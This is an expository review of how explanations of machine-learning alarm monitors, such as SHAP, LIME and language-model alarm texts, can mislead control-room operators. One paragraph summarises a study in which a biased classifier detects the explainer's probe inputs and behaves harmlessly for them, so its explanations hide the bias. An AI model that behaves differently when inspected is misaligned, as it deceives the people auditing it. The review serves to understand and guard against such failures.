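# Failure modes of explainable AI in safety-critical operation

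## What operators are shown when a monitoring model raises an alarm

Explainable AI research develops methods for showing people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, already had an explanation component. Similar methods are now used in control rooms. Chemical plants, power grids and spacecraft carry hundreds or thousands of sensors, and their owners increasingly add a monitoring model, a machine-learning model that reads the sensor data and raises or classifies alarms. Such a model can detect odd combinations of readings that a fixed limit on any one sensor would miss. But the operator, who supervises the installation and must act on the alarm, can't see why a neural network gave a score of 0.90 in the way they can see why a plain high-temperature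 alarm went off. Engineers therefore attach an explanation to the score, perhaps a ranked list of sensors or a sentence or two.

### From sensor readings to an alarm

In a small invented plant, a chemical reaction gives off heat, and water flowing through a jacket around the reactor carries the heat away. Sensors measure the reactor temperature (normally 80 °C), the opening of the cooling-water valve (normally 40%) and the temperature of the water leaving the jacket (normally 35 °C). No sensor measures the temperature of the water entering the jacket. A controller opens the valve when the reactor warms and closes it when the reactor cools.

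One afternoon the incoming water turns eight degrees warmer than usual. It removes less heat, the reactor slowly warms to 82 °C, and the controller opens the valve to 70%. With more water passing through, each litre picks up less heat, so the outlet temperature ends up within two degrees of normal.

This is a simplified version of a well-known test case from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used to test monitoring methods since 1993. One of its standard faults is a disturbance in the inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 measurements and 12 control settings as its variables, but not this temperature. When the temperature jumps, the control loop compensates by moving the valve, so *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem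 in Process Control* (2026) uses the jump as an example of a disturbance that leaves the plant's underlying behaviour intact.

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a common family of detectors turns readings into an alarm. At time $t$ the model takes in recent readings $X_t$ and computes a prediction $\hat{y}_t$ of the current readings $y_t$. The difference $r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ is the residual. A scoring rule turns the residuals so far into a single number $s_t$, and the alarm sounds when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau_t$. In the invented plant, the model predicts 80 °C and 40%, the readings are 82 °C and 70%, and the score is 0.90 against a threshold of 0.5. Other monitoring models assign a probability to each fault they have learned to recognise, without computing a residual.

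An alarm can be wrong before any explanation of it exists. Shi and colleagues applied the same scoring method to the residuals of five detectors and set each detector's threshold so that only 1% of the normal training data exceeded it. On later recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, four of the detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of the normal moments, while the fifth flagged 1.3%. An explanation of one of those false alarms could describe the score perfectly without describing anything that had happened to the water.

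### What the operator has to settle

The operator now has to work out whether the alarm is real, what started it, what to do, and how long there is to do it.

*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) separates three possible causes when a reading departs from expectation: the process changed, the instrument is failing, or something corrupted the value on its way to the screen. The operator needs to know which of these happened and to have a reason they can check. In the cooling loop, a reactor thermometer that had drifted two degrees high would at first produce much the same pair of readings as the warm water, because the controller would open the valve even though the reactor was healthy.

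Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) stress in *OperAItor* that a diagnosis does not by itself determine the right intervention, which also depends on the available equipment, what the procedures allow and the state of the process. They built a simulated reactor and distillation column with 22 alarms and ran 20 fault scenarios on it. Without intervention, 18 ended in a plant stop. In four scenarios, all involving loss of condenser cooling, an analysis of the available single actions found none that would have saved the run. Even a perfect explanation of the alarm would not have made any of those actions sufficient, although it might have spared the operator some futile attempts.

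The operator also has limited time to respond. The cooling valve is already at 70%, and once it is fully open, any further warming of the water goes straight into the reactor. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note for industry, sets out what anyone answering an alarm should be able to expect: to understand quickly what caused it and how serious it is, to know what to do next and in what order, to have enough time, and to know when the situation is back to normal. Similarly, *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that every alarm should have a defined response and that alarm levels should leave time to carry it out. Neither text is about machine learning, and that makes them a useful yardstick, because they start from the operator's task and not from what an algorithm can output.

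### The forms an explanation can take

The most common form of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input a share of the model's output. For the cooling loop, it might read "reactor temperature 56%, valve opening 44%".

A rule states a condition that leads to the alarm, such as a reactor temperature above 81 °C with the valve more than 60% open. Some models, such as decision trees, consist of rules, and a tree's explanation is the path that the current readings took through it. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) describes a maintenance system, built on data from a Portuguese metro operator, that uses several forms of explanation and shows different ones to different audiences. Machine-learning experts get decision paths and a list of top features, with entries such as "FFT of Reservoirs from Q1-size sliding window".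 Maintenance experts get a dashboard with the value, status and plots of the most relevant features, and a plain-language description.

An explanation can also be a similar past case. For example, an operator might be shown that today's readings resemble those of 14 July, when the cooling tower lost a fan. The software stores old cases as lists of numbers and retrieves the one closest to the present readings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) mentions one such system, which draws on 143 aero-engine faults that engineers had correctly diagnosed and fixed. This form of explanation is attractive because the old case can include its remedy.

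A counterfactual gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have led to a different output. For example, an operator might be shown "With the valve at 40%, the score would have been 0.40 and there would have been no alarm." This can be correct about the model, but an operator who took it as advice and closed the valve to 40% would deprive a warm reactor of cooling.

Finally, operators may be shown text, produced either by a template or by a language-model explainer, which is a language model that turns alarm data into sentences. In Klymenko's design, conventional detectors identify the cause and the language model only puts it into words. These forms of explanation can also be combined. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a conversational tool that can call up attributions, counterfactuals and similar cases for the same prediction.

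### The Shapley value and its baseline

Attributions need a closer look, because the percentages on the screen depend on a choice that the operator may never see. Suppose the score in the invented plant depends on two of the sensors as follows, with the outlet temperature playing no part:

| Reactor temperature | Valve opening | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 40% | 0.10 |
| 82 °C | 40% | 0.40 |
| 80 °C | 70% | 0.30 |
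| 82 °C | 70% | 0.90 |

The score rose by 0.80 in all when the normal temperature and valve readings were replaced with the actual ones. If the temperature is replaced first, it adds 0.30 and the valve then adds 0.50. If the valve is replaced first, it adds 0.20 and the temperature then adds 0.60. The order matters because the two readings together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages each reading's contribution over all the orders, giving 0.45 for the temperature and 0.35 for the valve.

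In symbols, let $N$ be the set of inputs and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the inputs in the subset $S$ have been revealed. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what input $i$ adds when it joins the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, and the formula does not specify what should replace the inputs outside $S$. One option is to use a baseline $b$, a fixed set of reference readings. Then $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{N \setminus S})$, where $f$ is the model and $x$ the actual readings, and the shares add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. SHAP, the common software method, usually draws the replacements from a sample of past data, so the shares add up to the difference between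 $f(x)$ and the model's average prediction.

The explanation changes if an engineer uses summer running as the baseline and the valve normally stands at 70% in summer. Revealing the valve's position then leaves the score unchanged, because the position equals the baseline. Revealing the temperature raises the score from 0.30 to 0.90, so the temperature is credited with the whole 0.60 increase. The valve's share of the explanation falls from almost half to none, although the alarm and the model are the same as before. Both explanations are correct, because the first compares the afternoon with an average day and the second compares it with a summer day.

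The problem extends beyond small examples. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that the different ways of applying the formula give very different results, and that some can credit an input the model never uses. They proposed the fixed-baseline version as mathematically justified, but someone still has to pick the baseline, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely offer a neutral one. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a Shapley value reported without its function $v$ is underdetermined. An operator who reads "valve opening 44%" therefore needs to know which baseline was used.

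The 53 variables of the Tennessee Eastman process have about nine quadrillion subsets, so the software approximates. Martens and colleagues warn that two approximate runs on the same model and data, with different random seeds, can produce different lists of important inputs.

Even so, attributions can be useful on a realistic plant. Gravanis and colleagues trained a neural network that recognised one of the Tennessee Eastman cooling-water faults with 99% accuracy. They then explained its output with SHAP and with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the actual reading. Both methods ranked the same three variables highest: reactor temperature, the cooling-water valve and the cooling-water outlet temperature. SHAP put reactor temperature first and Integrated Gradients put the valve first. An operator with either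 list would look in the right part of the plant. However, neither list could include the cooling-water inlet temperature, which had actually changed, because it was not an input to the model.

### True about the signal, false about the plant

The gap between a signal and what it represents is much older than machine learning. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. The control system sent the command to close it, and a light in the control room went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only the command the system had sent, not the valve's position. Reactor coolant escaped for more than two hours before the staff shut a second valve in the same line, and part of the core melted.

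The light correctly showed the state of a signal, but the operators took it to show the state of the plant.

An attribution such as "the valve opening contributed 0.35" describes arithmetic inside a model. The model worked on sensor readings, which may not reflect the state of the pipes. Martens and colleagues draw a similar distinction in banking between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". An operator with a warming reactor may not have time to sort out the difference, as a bank customer does.

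### Five ways to mislead

Explanations of alarms can mislead the people who act on them in at least five ways.

1. The explanation is plausible but not faithful: it looks right to its reader and misdescribes what the model computed.
2. The explanation is accurate but useless: it describes the computation correctly and leaves the operator no better able to decide what to do.
3. The explanation presents an association as a cause: the operator takes an input that moved along with the trouble for the root cause, the physical event that started it.
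4. The explanation costs too much attention: reading it takes more time or thought than the emergency leaves, above all in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can handle them.
5. The explanation wins trust where the model has not earned it: the operator relies on the model outside its validated domain, the range of operating conditions in which engineers have tested it and found it acceptable.

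Only unfaithfulness depends solely on the explanation and the model. Developers can test for it without an operator, and Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why do explanations fail?* that they should do so before assessing anything else. The other four failures can occur even when an explanation is perfectly faithful.

Bove and colleagues offer a way to locate such failures. In their account, a successful explanation needs a model that predicts accurately, an explainer that describes the model faithfully and meets the user's needs, and a user who understands the explanation and uses it properly. An unfaithful explanation is then a fault of the explainer. A useless one involves both the explainer and the user; Bove and colleagues call a related case a mismatch and cite doctors who were given attributions but would have preferred alternative hypotheses. Mistaking an association for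 a cause is typically the user's inference, though a display headed "likely causes" would strongly encourage it. Misplaced trust tends to arise when the model meets conditions it never learned and the user does not notice. Excess attention concerns the user but also depends on the time available, which has no separate place in the typology; the same user might cope well with the same screen on a quiet night shift.

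Bove and colleagues also expect failures to interact and even amplify one another, which could easily happen in the cooling loop. Suppose the incoming water is warmer than in any of the training data, and the model, which can also name faults, wrongly reports a sticking valve. The explainer faithfully gives the valve opening the largest share of the attribution. The operator sees a valve at an unusual 70% and an explanation that names it, and sends a technician to the valve while the reactor goes on warming. The operator has trusted the model outside its validated domain and mistaken an association for a cause. A thermometer on the inlet pipe would help here, but a more faithful explainer would not, because the explanation already reflects the model accurately.

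## Plausible explanations that misreport the model

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to its reader, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed. Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, depends on who is reading. A trainee may accept a ranked list of sensors that an engineer with twenty years at the plant finds absurd.

Either property can occur without the other. Suppose the screen in the cooling-loop example had read "Cooling water leaving the jacket is off its normal temperature: cooling impaired". An engineer would accept this at once, and it is true of the plant. But the model computed its score from only the reactor temperature and the valve opening, so the sentence misreports the model. This does harm when an operator uses the explanation to decide whether to believe the alarm. An operator who checks the outlet thermometer and finds a loose wire may dismiss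 the alarm as false while the reactor keeps warming, even though the model did not use that thermometer's reading.

Suppose that every cooling fault in the training data occurred while a maintenance flag was set to 1, and the model learned to rely on the flag. The explanation "maintenance flag 80%" would be faithful, and most operators would take it for a software error. Yet it would be the most useful information on the screen, because it shows that the model makes little use of data about the reactor itself. If a developer adjusted the explainer until its output seemed sensible to operators, the operators would no longer see this warning.

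Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, call explanations with high plausibility and low faithfulness "bogus explanations". The operator sees only the explanation, which looks sound even though it misreports the model.

### Two sensors that always agree

Faithfulness can be hard to judge even when the model's formula is known, as a small example shows. Plants often fit two temperature sensors at the same spot. Call their readings $a$ and $b$, with 0 for normal and 1 for too hot, and suppose that they always agree. The model computes $f(a,b) = a$, ignoring the second sensor. An engineer asks for Shapley values for the reading (1, 1), using a baseline of (0, 0).

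The calculation requires the model's output when only some readings have been revealed, and there are two common ways to fill in the rest. The independent version, which the literature usually calls interventional, replaces each unrevealed reading with its baseline value, regardless of what the other sensor shows. The conditional version uses $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, the expected output given the revealed readings. Since the sensors always agree, $b = 1$ implies $a = 1$. With nothing revealed, the expected output is almost 0 because hot readings are rare.

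| Revealed | Independent version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| neither sensor | $f(0,0) = 0$ | 0 |
| $a$ only | $f(1,0) = 1$ | 1 |
| $b$ only | $f(0,1) = 0$ | 1 |
| both sensors | $f(1,1) = 1$ | 1 |

In the independent version, sensor $a$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second and sensor $b$ never adds anything, so the shares are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever sensor comes first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Averaging over both orders gives each sensor 1/2, so sensor $b$ gets half the credit even though the model never reads it.

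The independent shares accurately reflect the formula. They correctly show a technician that a fault in sensor $a$ could raise this alarm on its own and a fault in sensor $b$ could not. The conditional shares accurately reflect how much an observer can learn about the model's output from each reading when the plant is running normally, but they misreport what the model used. This error could be serious, because an operator who sees equal shares for the two sensors may well conclude that the model has checked one against the other, when a drift in sensor $a$ alone would have set off the alarm.

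Researchers have disagreed for years about which version to use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through nearly the same example and treats the conditional result as misleading. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the independent version for almost every use, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one in risk management. The table illustrates the latter group's objection, since the independent version evaluates the model on the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. This is harmless when the formula is simply $a$, but a neural network would have had no such readings in its training data and might output anything. The conditional version avoids them but requires an estimate of how the sensors depend on one another, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley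 Values* (2023) counts as a disadvantage. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data depends on the application. That seems correct, but it leaves a problem in a control room, where a technician and an operator may use the same percentages to answer different questions. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers a decomposition that combines both kinds of explanation. A display based on it could show that sensor $b$'s half of the attribution comes entirely from its agreement with sensor $a$.

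### Why explanations of one alarm differ

The replacement rule is one of several choices that affect an explanation. In the cooling loop, changing the baseline from an average day to a summer day reduced the valve's share from almost half to nothing, even though the model and the alarm were the same. Changing the explanation method can alter the result as much.

Suppose the cooling-loop score levels off, so that with the valve at 70% the score is 0.90 at any reactor temperature near 82 °C. A gradient method measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each input at the current reading. It gives the temperature a share of zero, because a tenth of a degree either way does not change the score. The temperature's Shapley value for the same alarm is 0.45, because it compares 82 °C with 80 °C. LIME, another widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the current reading,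 runs the model on each, and fits a straight-line formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the closer copies. Its result will agree with the gradient if the copies stay near 82 °C, but will be closer to the Shapley value if they reach down to 80 °C.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different properties of the same function. This may be why SHAP and Integrated Gradients ranked different variables first for the Tennessee Eastman cooling fault. But sometimes one method is wrong, because of a poor approximation or a nonsensical query, and an operator can't tell from the two rankings whether this has happened.

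### Tests of faithfulness and their limits

Developers have tried to measure whether explanations are correct. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe two kinds of tests. Deletion tests remove or alter inputs in order of their supposed importance and record how much the model's output degrades. Localisation tests use artificial data in which the developers know where the signal is, and check whether the explanation points there.

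Neither kind of test can settle how to divide credit between the redundant sensors. If the tester deletes sensor $a$ by setting it to 0, the output drops from 1 to 0, while deleting sensor $b$ the same way changes nothing, which supports shares of 1 and 0. But if the tester fills in the deleted value from the other sensor, which is reasonable because real readings always agree, the output doesn't drop in either case, and equal shares look right. The result depends on the same choice that separated the two Shapley versions, so the test can't judge between them. A localisation test assumes that an accurate model must be using the intended signal, but here a model can be perfectly accurate while reading either sensor. Baer and colleagues note that the two families of tests can disagree about the same explanation.

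A cruder test avoids some of this by checking only whether the explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which show attributions as a heat map over an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and in a separate test trained networks on shuffled labels. If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change drastically when that learning is removed. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly did. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that involves no trained model. These maps had looked convincing because they outlined the object in the picture, as viewers expect.

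Passing the randomisation test does not show that a method is faithful, because a map that changes with the weights may still misrepresent them. Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that failing is also less conclusive than it seems, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and strong signals from those lower layers still shape the output. Even so, the test takes little enough compute to run on any explainer that highlights stretches of a sensor's history, and a developer would want a very good reason why an explanation stays the same after the model's weights are randomised.

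Developers can also deliberately build a model that misleads the explainer. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues wrapped a racially biased classifier in a second program that detected whether an input was a real record or an artificial one generated by an explainer. The program returned the biased decision for real people and a harmless one for artificial records, so the explanations named harmless features.

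The redundant sensors show why this works. Suppose one model computes $a$, another computes $b$, and a third outputs 1 only if both sensors read 1. All three raise the same alarms at every reading the plant will ever produce. Their independent Shapley values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), and the differences come entirely from readings where the sensors disagree, which never happen. Anyone who controls the model's behaviour at those readings controls the explanation. An exact conditional version would give (1/2, 1/2) for all three, so it could not be manipulated this way. Few suppliers of plant software have a motive for such a deception, but even without one, a neural network's behaviour at impossible readings is an accident of training and can distort the explanation just as much.

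### What an attribution cannot reveal

Some of these problems have no technical fix. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's share depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their supporters had often cited as advantages.

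A user may be unable to work out from the attribution how the model behaves near the current reading, for instance whether the score would rise or fall if the temperature dropped slightly. If temperature is the only input, the baseline is 80 °C and the current reading is 82 °C, completeness fixes the temperature's share as $f(82) - f(80)$. One model's score might climb steadily from 0.10 at 80 °C to 0.90 at 82 °C and keep climbing. Another's might also start at 0.10, but peak at 1.00 at 81.5 °C and fall back to 0.90 by 82 °C. The temperature's share is 0.80 in both cases, but cooling the reactor by a tenth of a degree would lower the first model's score and raise the second's.

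Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is general under two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the current reading, and some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. Then for every local behaviour and every attribution value, some model in the class has both. In the worst case, any rule for inferring behaviour from the attribution therefore does no better than guessing, because its false-positive rate is at least as high as its true-positive rate.

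That statement describes the worst model in a large class, and it doesn't apply where the model is known to be linear. Explanation methods might do better on real networks, so the team tested them on ten neural networks trained on each of several standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both for identifying which way to move an input and for determining whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

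None of this makes a Shapley value wrong for what it is defined to measure. The danger is that an operator will read "valve opening 44%" and infer that closing the valve a little will lower the score. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with the input changed. If the operator wants to know what the score would be at 81 °C, the software can feed in 81 °C and print the result. This still describes only the model, and it can involve a combination of readings that the plant never produces, but it does answer the operator's question about the score.

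In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can simultaneously match each trained model's own attributions, stay the same when engineers retrain the model, and put every pair of inputs in order. They checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The proof assumes that equally good training runs can produce one model that relies on the first of two correlated inputs and another that relies on the second. The redundant sensors meet this condition exactly, because no amount of plant data can distinguish the model $a$ from the model $b$. A fixed ranking must put one sensor ahead of the other, and that order will be wrong for some training run.

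This happens often in practice. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In one medical dataset, retraining reversed the order of a correlated pair 48% of the time. These rankings measure importance over a whole dataset, so the figures don't apply directly to the explanation of a single alarm. But control rooms have many correlated sensors. An operator who has learned over two years that a certain alarm "comes from" sensor $a$ could find it attributed to sensor $b$ after a routine software update, even though nothing in the plant has changed.

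One proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their attributions, and report two inputs as tied when the data don't show which matters more. A tie is probably better for an operator than an arbitrary order. But the average describes what models trained on this data tend to use, while the model that raised an alarm may depend on sensor $a$ alone. A technician who suspects that sensor would need to know this.

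### Explaining actuator faults on a simulated spacecraft

Small examples and theorems don't show how explanations behave on equipment with realistic physics. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin tested LIME and SHAP on a simulated spacecraft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels, which spin to turn the spacecraft. The spacecraft held its orientation against a steady disturbance in one scenario and approached a second spacecraft in the other, from either a fixed or a random starting position. During a fault, an actuator on one axis temporarily delivered only a fraction of the commanded force.

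For each run, Narayan and Martin trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 15 simulated flights to detect the fault, then tested it on another flight. They repeated this for 1,000 faulty flights per scenario and explained only the moments at which the forest had correctly reported a fault. Since they had introduced the fault themselves, they knew that the commanded and actual force or torque on the affected axis should rank highest among the inputs. They scored each explanation by its similarity to that ideal, with 1 for a perfect match.

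A flight's difficulty rating rose with the number of conditions it met out of three: the actuator kept at least half its strength, the fault began late, and the model had ten or more inputs. Easy flights met at most one condition and hard ones met all three. The F1 score in the table measures the forest itself, combining the share of faults it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct.

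| Approach scenario | LIME | SHAP | Forest's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same start, easy | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Same start, medium | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Same start, hard | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Random start, easy | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Random start, medium | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Random start, hard | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Explanations got worse as the faults became subtler and the forest weaker. With a fixed start, SHAP ranked a correct input among its top three in 82% of flights and LIME in 73%. With random starts, these figures fell to 64% and 60%, and the top input was correct in only 32% and 27%. In the simpler scenario, however, LIME's score rose from 0.79 on easy flights to 0.84 on medium ones, even though the forest's F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.56. It is also hard to say how much of the decline is due to subtlety, because the difficulty grades mix weak faults with late ones and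 with extra inputs. The number of extra inputs was especially closely associated with poor explanations.

The scores measure agreement with the injected fault, not faithfulness to the model. If a poorly trained forest reports a thruster fault because of a spurious pattern in the spacecraft's position, a faithful explanation should name the position, but it would score badly. Narayan and Martin suggest that SHAP is the more faithful method because its scores rise and fall with the forest's performance across the scenarios. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since they did not change the inputs and check how the forest's output changed. The result is troubling for ground operators whether or not SHAP is faithful. Severe faults are the ones they could most likely find without help, and for subtle faults the top of the explanation's list was usually wrong even when the alarm was right.

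### What wrong reasons do to people

Baer and colleagues tested whether an explanation's faithfulness affects how well people understand an AI. They showed 200 people artificial time series, each with a heat map over the stretch that had supposedly decided a simulated AI's classification. Depending on the group, the map overlapped the true deciding stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions in 20 more rounds without feedback.

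Participants' predictions were worse when the maps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so some inaccuracy may be harmless, though the experiment does not show how much. Even fully correct maps helped only some participants to predict well above chance. The most worrying result for a control room, which comes from an exploratory analysis, is that participants' ratings of their own understanding of the AI correlated with their performance only when the maps were fully correct.

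An explanation can also be wrong when the AI's answer is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. One group worked alone, one saw an AI's answer, one saw the answer with a short correct explanation, and one saw it with a short incorrect explanation. The AI's answer was always right. The incorrect explanations mentioned features that were visible in the photograph but belonged to a different style, so a quick look at the picture would not reveal the error. Each participant classified six buildings beforehand, twelve with the assigned help, and six afterwards without any.

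| Group | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The AI's advice was always correct, so every mistake in the three AI groups meant that someone had rejected a right answer. People who saw incorrect explanations did so almost twice as often as people who saw correct ones, a statistically significant difference, but they did not do significantly worse than people who saw only the answer. When Spitzer and colleagues asked participants to describe the styles in their own words, those who had read incorrect explanations showed significantly poorer understanding than those who had seen only the AI's answer. They also scored slightly lower than people who had worked without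 AI, but that difference was not significant.

The paper's abstract also reports that incorrect explanations damaged people's later ability to do the task alone, but the evidence for this is weak. Accuracy afterwards was nine points lower than with correct explanations, but the difference was not significant, and the results did not support the planned hypothesis about later performance. The incorrect explanations were wrong about architecture. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation on request, and nobody measured whether either matched its internal computation. The experiment is therefore evidence about plausible but false reasons, whatever their origin, and it applies to alarm texts written by language models as much as to attributions.

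*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 136 people, many with some knowledge of birds, identified birds in photographs with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong and whose explanations sometimes did not match its answer. A regression showed no direct effect of explanation correctness on the combined accuracy of the person and the AI. This may be partly because a mismatch can warn people that something is wrong. When the AI was wrong, experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time if the example pictures did not fit the AI's answer, and 29% of the time if they did. An obviously bad explanation may therefore do less harm than a plausible one, which is an argument against refining explanations only to make them more plausible.

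### Models simple enough to read

A common reply is that these problems come from explaining the wrong kind of model. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models that a person can follow directly, such as short rule lists or small decision trees. The core of her argument is strong. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and so must be wrong somewhere. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) point out in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that if an explanation left nothing out, one could use it in place of the model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* and list building interpretable models as one alternative to explaining black boxes afterwards.

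An interpretable rule gives explanations that are faithful in the strict sense. If the alarm rule is "reactor above 81 °C and valve more than 60% open", the operator can read the exact reason for an alarm without relying on an approximation or a baseline. Where such a rule detects faults as well as a neural network does, there seems to be little reason for a plant to choose the network, but whether it does depends on the installation. Rudin argues that interpretable models often sacrifice no accuracy when the inputs are meaningful quantities. However, a fault that shows only in the joint pattern of fifty sensors over ten minutes may not fit into a rule that anyone can read. A decision tree with 400 branches is interpretable in principle, but too large for an operator to use during a night-shift alarm.

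Redundant sensors also cause trouble with Lasso, a standard way of fitting a simple linear formula, because it tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and give the others a weight of zero. Caraker and colleagues include Lasso in their impossibility result for this reason. Given the two agreeing thermometers, it might produce the formula "score = $a$", which is short, exact and faithful, and then "score = $b$" after the next retraining. An operator who reads either formula correctly will know which thermometer the model uses, but could still wrongly believe that the data gave some reason to prefer it.

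## Alarm explanations written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to explain alarms in sentences, which are easier to read than a linear formula or a ranked list of sensors. The monitoring model raises the alarm, other software condenses it into a short data record, and the language model puts that record into words. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024) describes an early system of this kind, in which a physics-based tool made the diagnosis and a language model with restricted output explained it.

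### What the explainer receives

For the cooling loop, the record might contain the alarm score, the threshold, the two readings with their normal values, and their Shapley values. A language model could turn this into "The reactor is warming although the cooling valve has opened to 70%, so the cooling system is probably losing capacity." The first half of the sentence comes from the record, but the second half comes from what the language model learned about reactors during training. The second half is correct in this case, but the operator can't tell which part came from the record and may take the whole sentence for a finding of the monitoring model.

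*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a neural network classifies the wear of a cutting tool into three states from vibration data, and a language model explains the result. The language model receives the predicted state, the network's confidence, a second classifier's prediction, a flag for doubtful cases, a code for the recommended action, and attributions and trends for the five most influential inputs. It does not receive the vibration signals, the network's weights or any intermediate result. It therefore cannot determine what the network would have predicted from slightly different readings, or detect when an attribution misrepresents the network.

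Language models tend to fill gaps in the information they are given. When Chen and colleagues supplied only the predicted state and the confidence, 228 of the 349 replies that their software could parse made claims about inputs or trends, which the language model had not been given. Even when the model received the whole record, only 126 of 552 reports written with a minimal prompt reproduced every number correctly. With a detailed prompt that also fixed the interpretation of each number in advance, 550 of 552 reports matched the record in full. The main test used DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.8-Max did about as well.

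Chen and colleagues call such reports faithful because they match the record. If the attribution or prediction in the record is wrong, a perfectly faithful report repeats the error. The network scored about 98% (F1, averaged over the three wear states) on tools it had partly seen in training, and 56% on tools it had never seen. Chen and colleagues correctly note that this drop does not affect their evaluation of the reports, because the language model works from the record whether or not the prediction is right. For the same reason, a machinist should not read a 99% faithfulness score as a sign that the tool is really worn.

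### Asking why presupposes that

Asking a language model to explain a decision presupposes that there are reasons in favour of it, just as asking why a cooling valve is sticking presupposes that it is. The request doesn't invite the answer that there are no such reasons. If the monitoring model mistakes warm inlet water for a sticking valve, the language model receives a record headed "sticking valve", containing readings that fit that diagnosis reasonably well.

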